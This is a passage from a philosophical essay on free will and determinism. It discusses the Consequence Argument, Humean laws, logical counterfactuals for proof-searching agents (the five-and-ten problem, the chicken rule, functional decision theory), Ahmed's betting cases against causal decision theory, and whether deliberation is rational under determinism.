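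He supports this with a story about Alice, who has a button in front of her and no desire to press it. She doesn't press it, but she says that of course she was able to. If she had pressed it, she would have wanted to beforehand, since she wouldn't have pressed it otherwise. So she was able to do something, and if she had done it, the recent past would have been slightly different. Yet nobody would say that she can change the past. Van Inwagen would deny that she was able to press the button, because he has argued elsewhere that people can't do what they have no desire to do. That is hard to accept, because an option can seem open to someone who has no interest in it, as the studies of choosing suggest, and it would be strange if all such impressions were false. Still, the story only counters the charge that Lewis's position is absurd. It doesn't show that anyone in a deterministic world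 has the weak ability.

Lewis didn't show this either. Beebee and Mele point out in *Humean Compatibilism* (2002) that he simply asserts that determinism can rule out his raising his hand without making him unable to raise it. An incompatibilist can accept everything he says about counterfactuals and reply that it does make him unable.

In her own, more specific objection, Beebee imagines being at an auction where someone has just bid slightly more than her limit. She has a moment to decide whether to raise her hand, and decides not to. Lewis says she could have raised it, and that a small miracle would have come first. But her decision to raise it might *be* that miracle. Her ability to decide to raise it would then be an ability to break a law, which Lewis says nobody has. Lewis had claimed that the miracle would never be one of our acts, because an act that didn't actually happen can't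 begin until history has already changed. Beebee replies that this applies to every event that didn't happen, including the miracle itself, so each would need an earlier miracle and no divergence could ever start.

The objection shows that Lewis's distinction between weak and strong abilities depends on where the first difference falls, which seems the wrong thing for it to depend on. It doesn't show that he is wrong about the café, where the first difference may well come before any decision. In a later talk, *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends him against van Inwagen's charge but still thinks he can't rule out abilities to perform miracles. She argues that he needs a broadly conditional account of ability. Such an account makes it easy to state the difference between ordering tea and throwing a stone faster than light. A cheaper pot of tea might have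 changed the woman's order, but no inducement would get the stone past the speed of light.

Lewis later began his own account, in an outline found among his papers after his death in 2001 and introduced by Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle in *Nihil Obstat*. On this account, a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it, where an obstacle is a "robust preventer". An incompatibilist will presumably ask why the full past and the laws, which together prevent the tea, are not robust enough.

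### Laws that only describe

Schlick said that laws of nature describe what happens and don't force anything to happen. Beebee and Mele develop this idea into a reply to the Consequence Argument. They imagine a scribe, Sam, who writes down everything that happens until the world ends, and an expert in patterns, Pat, who then looks for regularities in the list. On a Humean view, the laws are just some of these regularities. In Lewis's version, the best known, they are the generalisations in the summary of the whole list that best combines simplicity with information. On a non-Humean view such as David Armstrong's, a law is a real connection between properties that makes later events follow from earlier ones.

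Beebee and Mele give the example of Fred, who will have toast tomorrow. Most philosophers agree that the truth of "Fred will have toast tomorrow" doesn't stop him from skipping breakfast. If Humean laws are a summary of what happens, including tomorrow's toast, then the summary doesn't stop him either. He could skip breakfast, and if he did, the laws would be a little different. This reply isn't available on Armstrong's view, because the connections that lead to the toast are already in place today.

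This appealing argument seems to prove too much. The past alone doesn't rule out Fred moving his arm faster than light tomorrow, so by the same reasoning he is able to do that too. Beebee and Mele accept that he is able to in what they call a bare sense, and add a more demanding sense. In the demanding sense, Fred is able to raise his arm if it is possible, in the bare sense, for him to decide to raise it, and he would raise it if he decided to. He isn't able to move it faster than light in this sense, because in the nearest world where he decides to, he tries and fails. This account is close to the conditional analysis and has the same problem with Lehrer's guest. The past and the laws of logic don't rule out her deciding to take a red sweet, so she counts as able to take one.

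The reply also raises a problem about luck that compatibilists usually treat as a problem for libertarians. Beebee and Mele describe Barney, who decides to steal his neighbour's cake. In another world with exactly the same past, he decides to go bowling. His character and reasoning can't explain the difference, since both were the same up to that moment. The different laws don't explain it either if they differ only because of what Barney decides.

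Loew and Hüttemann (2022), in *Are we free to make the laws?*, think the toast argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Suppose Fred is in a taxi to the airport to catch the only flight that would get him to his conference in time, and it is a fact about the future that the airline will cancel it. That fact stops him from getting there in time because the cancellation isn't up to him, whereas the fact about the toast is harmless only because the toast is up to him. So before we can say that Humean laws are harmless, we need to know whether they are up to us.

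Loew and Hüttemann offer a different argument to fill this gap. If a fact is up to someone, and another fact would lack a complete basis without it, the other fact is up to her too. For example, if a candidate wins a show of hands by a single vote, any supporter who could have kept her hand down could have stopped the candidate from winning. A very simple law might be that whenever the café and the woman are in state S, she orders coffee. If S occurs three times, then on the Humean view the law is true because coffee follows each time. Without one of those orders, but with everything else the same, including S, the generalisation would be false. Each order therefore helps to make the law true, and if the order is up to her, so is the law. They extend this to realistic laws about particles by adding that if an action is up to someone, so is at least one of the smaller facts it consists of.

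The conclusion is deliberately conditional on a Humean view of laws. For anyone who holds that view, the premise that the laws aren't up to us already contains van Inwagen's conclusion, so he can't use it to persuade a Humean compatibilist. This doesn't show that the woman's order is up to her, and someone who is certain that laws are never up to anyone could reverse the argument and conclude that it isn't. The argument also avoids saying that Fred can outrun light, since it gives us no reason to think he ever had that power.

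Critics have responded to the Humean reply in opposite ways. Hetherington, in *So Far Incompatibilism and the Consequence Argument*, accepts that it works against the original argument but claims that a modified "so-far" version recovers the essential point. *Humean Laws, Humean-law Compatibilism, and the Consequence Argument* denies that the argument was ever properly aimed at Humeans, who mean something different by determinism. A more basic worry is that if laws only summarize what happens, they may not be able to limit what anyone does, yet we would like to say that nobody can outrun light *because* of a law. Loew and Hüttemann admit that this problem is serious but think it affects the Humean view of laws in general. The reply to van Inwagen depends on that view, and philosophers of science have reasons for and against it that have nothing to do with free will.

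### What an explanation of the feeling can contribute

Both sides agree that, in a deterministic world, no possible history with our exact past and laws includes ordering the tea. They disagree about whether being able to order it requires such a history. *Compatibilist libertarianism* argues that List's theory of agential possibility fails to address this traditional problem. The same objection would apply to the planning account if it were offered as a refutation of van Inwagen, because a planner could label the tea "reachable" whether the premises of the Consequence Argument were true or false.

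The premises, however, rely heavily on seeming obvious, and the planner helps explain why they do. It searches forward from the present state, and no action leads to a different past, so the past never gets the label. The laws don't get it either, because the planner uses them to calculate results and never changes them. A creature that decided this way would find it obvious that it could reach tea but not the past or the laws. It would notice a conflict only when somebody showed it that the past and the laws together imply coffee. People who meet the Consequence Argument for the first time are in roughly the same position.

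If this is where the intuition comes from, it supports less than the repaired argument needs. It seems obvious to the planner that none of its actions would *bring about* a different past or different laws, and Lewis accepts this. Premise UL is stronger because it requires that the laws would still have been true if an agent had taken any action open to her. A planner searching forward doesn't work out what would have had to be different beforehand. A theory of how people decide therefore gives some independent support to Graham's claim about our intuitions, which he bases on ordinary usage. That support depends on the evidence that people plan in this way, which is still thin.

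An incompatibilist doesn't have to rely on that intuition, either. She may believe, after reflection, that laws of nature govern events and that nobody can do what the past and the laws together rule out. Beebee herself thinks that limiting what we can do is part of the concept of a law. Learning how a brain labels its options wouldn't refute this. Compatibilists face difficulties too, because if determinism is true, they must deny that the past and the laws would both have been the same had someone acted otherwise. Denying this about the past is no easier than denying it about the laws, and in *Compatibilism and Control over the Past*, Swenson argues that the past poses a serious challenge for compatibilists in general. *No Easy Compatibilism* makes a similar point about the difficulties of compatibilism and disputes the claim by List and two other recent authors that determinism is no threat.

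Bajić concludes that constructive debate becomes very difficult if we strictly interpret the conditions that a fair counterexample to beta has to meet. Since Hausmann's proof, the more useful disagreement is about UL. Part of it concerns whether laws govern events or summarise them, which studying how people decide will not settle. The rest concerns which kind of ability we should care about. The conditional kind is enough if the woman wants to know whether to bother comparing the two drinks. But if she wants to know whether anyone could deserve punishment for a choice, van Inwagen can still insist that she needs the kind that determinism rules out.

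## Making sense of actions a deterministic program will never take

The commuter's program can work out what would follow from taking a taxi because its figures cover fares and traffic but not the program itself. Suppose a programmer adds the program's full code to its description of the world. The program could then calculate, before comparing any options, that it will return "bicycle". What a deterministic program returns for given figures is a mathematical fact, so "the program returns 'taxi'" is false in the same way as "7 × 8 = 54". But to score the taxi, the program still has to work out what would follow from returning "taxi".

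The usual tools give no sensible answer. In classical logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so it is equally true that the taxi would score 10 and that it would score a million. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that in probability theory, an agent that is certain it won't take an action gives that action probability zero, so the probability of any result given the action is zero divided by zero. Lewis's theory of counterfactuals judges a conditional by possible worlds where its supposition is true. But mathematics is the same in every possible world, so no such world exists, and the theory counts every conditional of this kind as true.

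Philosophers call these conditionals counterpossibles, and some seem much better than others. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, mention P = NP, the claim that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The conditional "if P = NP were true, the encryption that protects the internet would fail" would still seem right after somebody had proved that P ≠ NP. A program that compares consequences needs to tell good counterpossibles about its own output from bad ones.

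McCarthy's method was to cut the wires and feed in a signal from outside, which works if somebody has shown the program where to cut. Demski and Garrabrant explain the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. That world has no controller, and her own action is one more fact about it.

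### An agent that searches for proofs

In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev imagined a deterministic program, world(), that contains another deterministic program, agent(). The agent can read the code of both, and its task is to make world() return the highest number possible. Since world() takes no input, it can only ever return one number, and Nesov concedes in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) that controlling such a program looks meaningless at first.

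Slepnev's example is Newcomb's Problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A person can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected her to leave the open one. In the program, the predictor simply runs the agent's code. Action 1 is taking the closed box, and action 2 is taking both:

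```
world():
    closed = 1000000 if agent() = 1, otherwise 0
    if agent() = 1: return closed
    if agent() = 2: return closed + 1000

agent():
    go through all proofs up to a fixed length
    whenever one proves "if agent() = a then world() = u",
        write down the pair (a, u)
    return the a that has the highest u
```

The search soon proves that action 1 gives 1,000,000 and action 2 gives 1,000, so the agent returns 1. Both proofs need only the code of world().

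Since the agent returns 1, "agent() = 2" is false, and anything follows from it. This raises the question of why the search doesn't also prove that action 2 gives ten billion. Slepnev explains that such a proof would make the agent return 2, because ten billion is the highest number on its list. "agent() = 2" would then be true, and world() would have to return ten billion, which it never does. So the search can't find such a proof unless arithmetic proves falsehoods. The conditional for the chosen action is true in the ordinary way, because the agent does take that action.

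Slepnev thought this gave him a workable concept of "could", though only for an agent reasoning about itself. A commenter pointed out that it explains little about the rejected action. If the search finds that action 1 gives 5 and action 2 gives 1,000, the agent will take action 2 and get 1,000, but nothing shows that it *would have* got 5 by taking action 1. That claim has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found a certain theorem.

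In another exchange in the comments, a reader asked what proofs add to the much simpler method of replacing each call to agent() with a constant and seeing what world() returns. Slepnev admitted that they don't add much. They help when world() contains a differently written program that provably gives the same output as agent(), because the agent can find the proof itself and doesn't need every copy marked in advance.

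### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants only money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the universe U returns 10 if the agent A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. A looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It should take the $10, but if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5.

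Let S be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose that S is provable. A long enough search will find the proof.
2. According to S, $5 is better than nothing, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe then returns 5, which makes the first half of S true. "A() = 10" is false, so the second half is true as well, just as it would be with any other number in place of 0.
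4. So if S is provable, S is true. The formal system can prove this itself, because the reasoning uses only the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

By Löb's theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. So the system can prove "if S is provable, then S" only for statements it can prove anyway, even though its proofs are supposed to be reliable for every statement.

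The agent has made no logical error, and S is true. But "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent uses this statement as a reason not to take it. Thinking for longer won't help, because the agent will never find evidence against S.

Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids this problem because it searches for proofs up to a length limit and uses the highest number it has found for each action, so the proof that $10 gives 10 overrides any proof of a lower number. But the limit is arbitrary, and if the world is complicated enough, that proof will be too long. An agent with no limit has to stop somewhere, and may stop at a bad proof.

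Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An agent that looked for short proofs first and then took the better action would get the $10. But Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how this can fail too. If we add a long calculation to the part of the universe that pays 10, the genuine proof has to go through all of it, while the spurious proof can skip it because it doesn't depend on what that part would pay. If the long calculation comes out to 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the right bill because of a spurious proof.

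No machine can be sure that its hardware will work, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty does not solve the problem. They describe an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because the damage would have made it insane. The probability of turning right is no longer zero, but the agent has learned nothing about the road on the right. Forcing it to try each action at random now and then gives it real experience, but the results can differ from those of being disposed to take the action. A security guard who steals once, unpredictably, may get away with it, while a guard disposed to steal would never have been hired by an employer who is good at judging character.

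### Acting against any proof of what you will do

Nesov proposed a repair that he and others call "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing its actions, the agent checks whether the formal system proves that the agent won't take one of them. If so, the agent immediately takes that action. Slepnev worked out the consequences in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). If the system never proves anything false, it can't contain such a proof, because the agent would then take the action and make the conclusion false. So the agent never acts on this rule, and the system never proves a conditional merely because it has disproved the "if" part.

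In Newcomb's Problem, suppose the system proved that taking only the closed box gives 42. It also proves that taking only the closed box gives 1,000,000. Since the two payoffs differ, these proofs together imply that the agent doesn't take only the closed box. The agent would then take only the closed box, and the system would have proved a falsehood.

The rule has several drawbacks. Slepnev's version needs an oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given statement has a proof. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, objects that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. But Benson-Tilsen proved that, for the simple class of proof-searching agents in the paper, the only search order that guarantees the best result is one that first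 checks, for each action, whether it leads to the highest possible payoff. This order has the same effect as the rule. If the system proved that the agent won't take an action, it would also prove that the action leads to the highest payoff, and the agent would then take it.

A conditional about an action the agent never takes can be provable and still not be sensible. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if arithmetic proves that doing so would yield 10. Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the agent finds no such proof and takes action 2. Yet arithmetic does prove that action 1 yields 0, because the agent would take action 1 only after finding a proof that exists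 only if arithmetic is inconsistent. Most people would say that action 1 would have yielded 10. Checking for a proof that the agent won't take action 1 wouldn't detect the bad conditional, because arithmetic can't prove that either.

The chicken rule keeps each action epistemically open, since the agent can't prove which one it will take. But people don't seem to need this ignorance to reason well. Someone choosing between $5 and $10 knows she will take the $10, and can still say what would happen if she took the $5. She may think "I'd have to be blind!", as Demski and Garrabrant suggest, but she still sees that she would end up with less money.

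### Letting the rest of the world follow the algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein want a method that works when other things depend on the same decision. Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory rates an action by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the action can't affect. If the other program has probability *p* of cooperating, cooperation is worth 2*p* and defection is worth 2*p* + 1, so defection always rates higher. But the programs are certain to do the same thing, and each gets more if both cooperate than if both defect.

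One of Soares and Fallenstein's formalisations uses a graph of what depends on what, with a single point for the algorithm that both programs run. To evaluate cooperation, we set that point to "cooperate" and let the change spread, so that both programs cooperate. This gives the answer they want, but somebody has to draw the graph, and they have no general way to recognise the same algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately scrambled code. They also can't say how far the change should spread. It obviously affects an opponent programmed to copy the agent 80% of the time, but it is much less clear how it affects one that never refers to the agent and instead bases its decisions on a rough model of it.

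Their other formalisation doesn't use a graph. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to one of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it finds no proof that either action gives 3, then proves that cooperating gives 2, and cooperates. The method needs an oracle, and it fails where no proof exists, as in a world with real chance. It can also recommend the wrong action for a program other than itself. Suppose a program always returns "low", where "high" gives 3, "medium" gives 2 and "low" gives 1. We can prove that the program doesn't return "medium", so we can also prove that if it returns "medium", it gets 3. If the method checks "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium".

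This last failure matters for free will. The woman in the café already knows she ordered coffee when she says she could have had tea, and someone who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise is asking about another person's past decision. Even if a proof-based method works for an agent that is still deciding, it may fail for decisions like these. It would then explain at most what "I can" means, and we would still need an account of "she could have".

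Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, defines a good decision using the idea behind the graph. An agent should ask which output of its decision function would have the best results, wherever in the world that function runs. Joe Carlsmith shows how strange this is in *Can you control the past?* If you have a perfect software twin light-years away, then on this view you can write on the twin's whiteboard by writing on your own, with no delay. In notes on that essay, Soares replies that this seems like magic only if "you" refers to one physical copy, and that if you are the algorithm, you are already in both places.

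That makes the case of exact copies easier to accept, but it leaves open what to suppose in other cases. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed the theory in 2018, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly treat the supposition as a counterpossible, in which a mathematical function returns something other than its actual output. They don't explain how to compute the probability of an outcome under this supposition, and they list this as the main open question. Schwarz also describes a case in which the person can see a million dollars in one of the boxes. Under the theory, what she sees is irrelevant, because she must consider what would be in the box if her decision function had a different output.

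More recent work states the assumptions more clearly but still needs them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies learning agents whose behaviour may be linked because they work in similar ways. Game theory normally assumes that if one player acted differently, the others would carry on as before. The paper instead describes explicitly how the players depend on each other, which makes mutual cooperation a stable result in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. But this description is an input to the theory, and the paper says that evaluating such counterfactuals requires assumptions. Logicians are still working on counterpossibles in general, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

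### Betting on the past and on the laws

Philosophers have run into a similar problem with human actions. To say what would happen if a person in a deterministic world acted otherwise, a theory must suppose that either the past or the laws were different. Lewis's theory supposes different laws, by allowing small miracles. Arif Ahmed turned this into a betting problem in *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010).

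Suzie believes in determinism and also thinks she acts freely. She has to raise or lower her hand, and each movement places a bet on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Lower hand | win $1 | lose $10 |

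Nothing Suzie does now can affect the world in 10 million BC, so causal decision theory holds P fixed. In each column, raising her hand pays more, so under the theory she should raise it. But if she raises it, nothing ever determined that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She can know all this in advance. A bookmaker could offer her the same bet repeatedly and take a dollar every time she followed the theory.

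Ahmed also describes the situation as a bet on whether the actual laws of nature hold for the next five minutes:

| | The laws hold | The laws fail |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | lose $1 | win $10 |
| Lower hand | win $1 | lose $10 |

Suzie is certain that the laws will hold. The only reason to raise her hand is the $10 in the right-hand column, a payoff in worlds where a miracle has happened. Those worlds matter in the theory because Lewis uses them to determine what would have happened if she had acted differently.

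He developed a separate case about the laws in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013). In the version that Adam Elga gives in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, D says that some particular deterministic regularities are laws without exceptions. Your evidence favours D. You raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny it, and let us say that you win $1 if you are right. Obviously you should endorse D. If we use Lewis's counterfactuals, though, the possible results are these:

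| | If you were to endorse D | If you were to deny D |
|---|---|---|
| D is true and you will endorse it | $1 | $1, because a miracle would have made D false |
| D is true and you will deny it | $0, because a miracle would have made D false | $0 |
| D is false | $0 | $1 |

Denying D never does worse, and it does better if D is false. The theory therefore recommends denying D unless your evidence makes it certain, however strong that evidence is. As Schwarz observes in *Decision-making under determinism*, you would then be signalling something you are confident is false.

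One defense of causal decision theory is that Ahmed's first table is misleading, since a determinist should see that only two of its four results can happen: Suzie raises her hand and loses $1, or lowers it and wins $1. Ahmed agrees that only these two are possible, but replies that the theory itself gives weight to the others. Denying that anyone acts freely in a deterministic world doesn't help much either. Ahmed changes the laws so that Suzie has only an 80% chance of losing if she raises her hand, and the same chance of winning if she lowers it. Raising it now loses $1 or wins $3, while lowering it wins $1 or loses $3. On average, she loses 20 cents by raising her hand and gains 20 cents by lowering it, but the theory still recommends raising it.

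Cian Dorr's view of counterfactuals gives Suzie better advice. Schwarz writes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that Dorr argues that in a deterministic world the past would have been different if we had acted differently. On this view, P would be false if she raised her hand and true if she lowered it, so she should lower it. Ahmed objects that a theory built on this kind of dependence is no longer a *causal* decision theory, since nobody thinks Suzie causes events in 10 million BC.

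Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, tries to keep both the past and the laws fixed. On this view, if you had chosen differently, the laws would still have held and the universe would still have started the same way. Each claim sounds right on its own, but if determinism is true, no possible world combines both with the different choice, so Gallow can't explain them by pointing to such a world. Calum McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* (2024), defends causal decision theory by appealing to context, much as Kratzer did to explain "can".

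Elga argues that there is no complete escape for a causal decision theorist. As Melissa Fusco summarises the challenge in her reply, no way of supposing that you act can both give the right answer about the laws and recommend taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's Problem tied to those laws. Ahmed prefers evidential decision theory, in which you evaluate an action by how things probably are *given* that you do it, so Suzie should lower her hand. But this theory also depends on the fraction that became zero over zero for an agent certain of its own action. Ahmed's bets give us a reason to stop asking what would have happened, but conditioning on the action instead can also go wrong, as the five-and-ten problem shows.

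### Has "would" disappeared?

The commuter's program puts "taxi" in place of its output and runs the rest of the model. This works even though its real output is "bicycle". If brains plan in roughly this way, the calculation that makes tea seem open to the woman in the café also works, whatever she ends up ordering. She has no access to her own code, and the model she uses to think about tea presumably leaves out most of the machinery that will determine her choice.

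When the program is part of the world it reasons about, the general question of what "would" means becomes the question of which other facts change along with the action. Every method so far needs part of the answer to be supplied. Soares and Fallenstein need someone to draw the graph, and Lewis needs a ranking of possible worlds. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that we find such problems easy because we look at them from outside. When we ask how a different agent would do in the same situation, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and so solved most of the problem. They also reject the reply that agents simply invent their counterfactuals, because it doesn't explain what intelligent agents do to make good decisions.

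The remaining question is narrower than the old one, and it hardly matters in the café example. Dorr changes the distant past, Lewis adds a miracle, and functional decision theory changes the output of an algorithm, but all three accounts presumably imply that if the woman had ordered tea, she would have got tea. They differ when something else copies her choice, predicts it, or pays out according to what determined it.

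## Checking whether deliberation matters when the outcome is fixed

Suppose the woman in the café accepts that her choosing is a planning process in her brain and that earlier causes have already settled what she will order. She may wonder why she should keep comparing the drinks. If she is already going to order coffee, it may seem that she could close the menu and wait for that to happen.

Ancient philosophers called this the Lazy Argument, because anyone who followed it consistently would do nothing at all. Cicero gives it in *De Fato*, his book on fate, which the Logic Museum website has in Latin and English:

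1. If it is your fate to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero notes that the argument doesn't depend on fate. We can replace "it is your fate to recover" with "it has always been true that you will recover", and the rest of the argument still follows. So it should worry anyone, determinist or not, who thinks that statements about the future are already true or false.

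The Stoic Chrysippus held that everything happens by fate, but he denied that this makes deliberation pointless. He distinguished two kinds of fact. "Socrates will die on that day" may be a simple fact, which holds whatever Socrates does. Other facts require something else to be true as well. Laius cannot have a son, Oedipus, without sleeping with a woman, and Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Chrysippus thought fate settles such outcomes together with the steps that lead to them, so recovering from an illness and calling the doctor are "co-fated".

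The mistake is easier to see if we separate two readings of the first premise. The first is that a patient who will in fact recover will recover, whether she in fact calls the doctor or not. This is true, and it is all that determinism supports, but it doesn't make the call pointless. The second reading, which would make the call pointless, is that she would recover even if she didn't call. This is false for a patient whose infection is fatal without treatment, even if it was settled long ago that she would call and be cured.

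A stubborn patient might reply that perhaps she is fated not to call a doctor. That may be true, but if she stays in bed because of this thought, the thought helps cause her death. Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, preferred to argue that if everything has prior causes, nature ties all events into one web, necessity produces them all, and nothing is in our power. This resembles the Consequence Argument. Chrysippus's point about doctors doesn't answer it, because he explained why it is worth acting without addressing whether anyone could have acted differently.

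### "Me" and "physics" as rivals

Chrysippus also compared a person to a roller. Somebody has to push it before it moves, but after that it rolls because of its own shape, so the push and the shape both cause its motion. Similarly, something a person sees may prompt her to respond, while her own nature determines how.

Yudkowsky thinks people picture this kind of competition between themselves and the laws of nature. In *Thou Art Physics*, he draws it as a causal diagram with one arrow from "Me" to "Future" and another from "Physics" to "Future". In this picture, if physics completely determines the future, "Me" can't affect it. He thinks the picture influences which arguments sound reasonable to people, even though they don't hold it as a philosophical belief. For example, when researchers use a scanner to detect brain activity during a decision, reporters announce that your brain makes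 your choices and you don't.

His correction puts "Me" inside "Physics". The physics that determines the woman's order includes her weighing one drink against the other. We can see how fingers, thumb and palm make up a hand, so nobody asks whether the hand picks up the cup or only its parts do. It is harder to think this way about a person, because we can't see how atoms make one up. Many levels of organisation lie between a thought and an electron, so it is easy to treat them as separate.

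The faulty diagram fits the surveys in which people took determinism to mean that their thoughts would make no difference, but it describes this mistake more than it explains it. Byrnes's account of the Active Self gives a reason why people would draw "Me" with no arrows leading into it.

Yudkowsky goes further and suggests calling his position "Requiredism", because he thinks choice and control *require* determinism, at least in some patches of the universe. If nothing determined the future, he argues, the woman couldn't determine it either. He is right that her preference for coffee has to lead dependably to an order for coffee, but the link can be dependable and still have exceptions. If the commuter's program returned a random answer one morning in a thousand, it would still control how she got to work on the other mornings. One of his readers also complained that his solution doesn't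 address the possibility that people are machines that use real indeterminism.

Something can be part of physics without having a role in what happens next. The nineteenth-century biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle on a steam engine, which is as physical as the pistons but does nothing to move the train. The corrected diagram allows deliberation to affect what happens next, but only evidence about brains can show that it does.

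### The room with two doors

A determinist who deliberates may also be inconsistent. In *An Essay on Free Will*, van Inwagen argues that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something without believing it is possible for her to do it. He imagines a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but has no idea which is which. The man can consider which handle to try first, but he can't deliberate about which door to leave by, because he thinks one of those options isn't available. A determinist who believes that only one of her options is really possible, and doesn't know which, seems to be in the same position. According to van Inwagen, anyone who rejects free will therefore faces "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency", since she contradicts her theory every time she deliberates.

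Hardly anyone disputes that deliberation involves some belief in freedom. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* explains that the dispute is over the content of that belief. Van Inwagen thinks it is about the future itself. In *Metaphysics* (2009), he compares decisions to forks in a road and says that a person has free will if more than one fork is sometimes open to her.

Even if van Inwagen is right, the belief could be false. Hector-Neri Castañeda also thought that deliberators presuppose freedom, but he allowed that this freedom might be an illusion. In that case, he wrote, "the universe is ugly", because we would have to assume a falsehood to think about what to do. *Rational Deliberation and the Sense of Freedom* draws on Kant to argue that reason is a guide to truth, so it could not inevitably give us a false sense of ourselves. The planning account suggests a reason to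 doubt this argument, since a planner that labels every action as reachable by default may choose very well without having checked the label.

### Open as far as I can tell

In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) agrees that people who deliberate take their options to be open, but denies that this is a belief about causes. The determinist in the café believes that earlier events have determined her order, whatever it is, but she doesn't believe they have determined that she will order tea, or that she will order coffee. So she contradicts herself only if deliberating also commits her to thinking that nothing has determined her order.

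To find out whether it does, Kapitan imagines a hiker who stops at a fork while a companion questions him. The hiker says he can take either path, depending on which he chooses. When asked whether anything will cause him to choose the left or the right, he answers that he isn't aware of any such thing, and that as far as he can tell it is up to him. Kapitan concludes that a person presumes an action to be open when, and only when, she presumes two things:

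- She would do it if she chose to, and only if she chose to.
- No set of her own beliefs implies that she will do it, or that she won't.

The first presumption isn't enough without the second. Kapitan's example is Nadia, who believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. She also knows that it would give her a horrible rash, dislikes the taste, and believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it, so chocolate isn't an open option for her. The woman in the café has no such belief about either drink. She can consistently make both presumptions about tea and about coffee while being certain that earlier causes have settled her order.

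Kapitan also points out that some determinists deliberate while denying that they believe their choices are undetermined. He admits they might hold this belief without noticing it, but he thinks we shouldn't accuse people of inconsistency lightly.

His second condition alone would give the wrong result about the two doors, since everything the man believes is compatible with his leaving by either one. In *Sceptical Deliberations* (2020), Chevarie-Cossette gives a similar example. Beau is deciding between two films when he learns that one of them is no longer showing, though not which. It would be irrational for him to keep deliberating about which to see as if he had learned nothing. Dana Nelkin and Derk Pereboom, who both think that determinists can deliberate rationally, concede that ignorance of what you will do doesn't explain cases like this.

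They also require a belief that deliberating will work. In Pereboom's version, a person deciding between two actions must believe of each that if she judged it to be best, she would normally do it on that basis. The man in the room can't believe this about both doors, because one of them would stay shut even if he decided to open it. The woman can believe it about both drinks. If determinism is true, it fixes her order through her judgement, so what she orders still depends on what she judges best. Kapitan's first condition already separates the two cases in much the same way.

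For deliberation to matter, it also has to affect the outcome through the decision it leads to. Chevarie-Cossette describes an eccentric dean who promises a man a job if the man deliberates about whether to accept it, although nobody has offered it to him. Deliberating would get the man the job, but not because of anything he decided.

Some philosophers think that this requirement is still too weak. Cohen (2017) imagines someone who believes that all her actions will result from deterministic manipulation. Cohen thinks that recent compatibilist accounts wrongly count her deliberation as rational, and that an ordinary determinist's position is not relevantly different. *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) likewise argues that Pereboom can't explain how the case he wants to defend differs from an irrational one. Much depends on how the manipulation works. If the manipulator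 would make her act the same way whatever she concluded, her deliberation is as useless as the man's at the locked door. If the manipulator gives her reasons that she then weighs, her conclusion still decides what she does. She may have grounds to resent the manipulation, but she does not seem to have contradicted herself.

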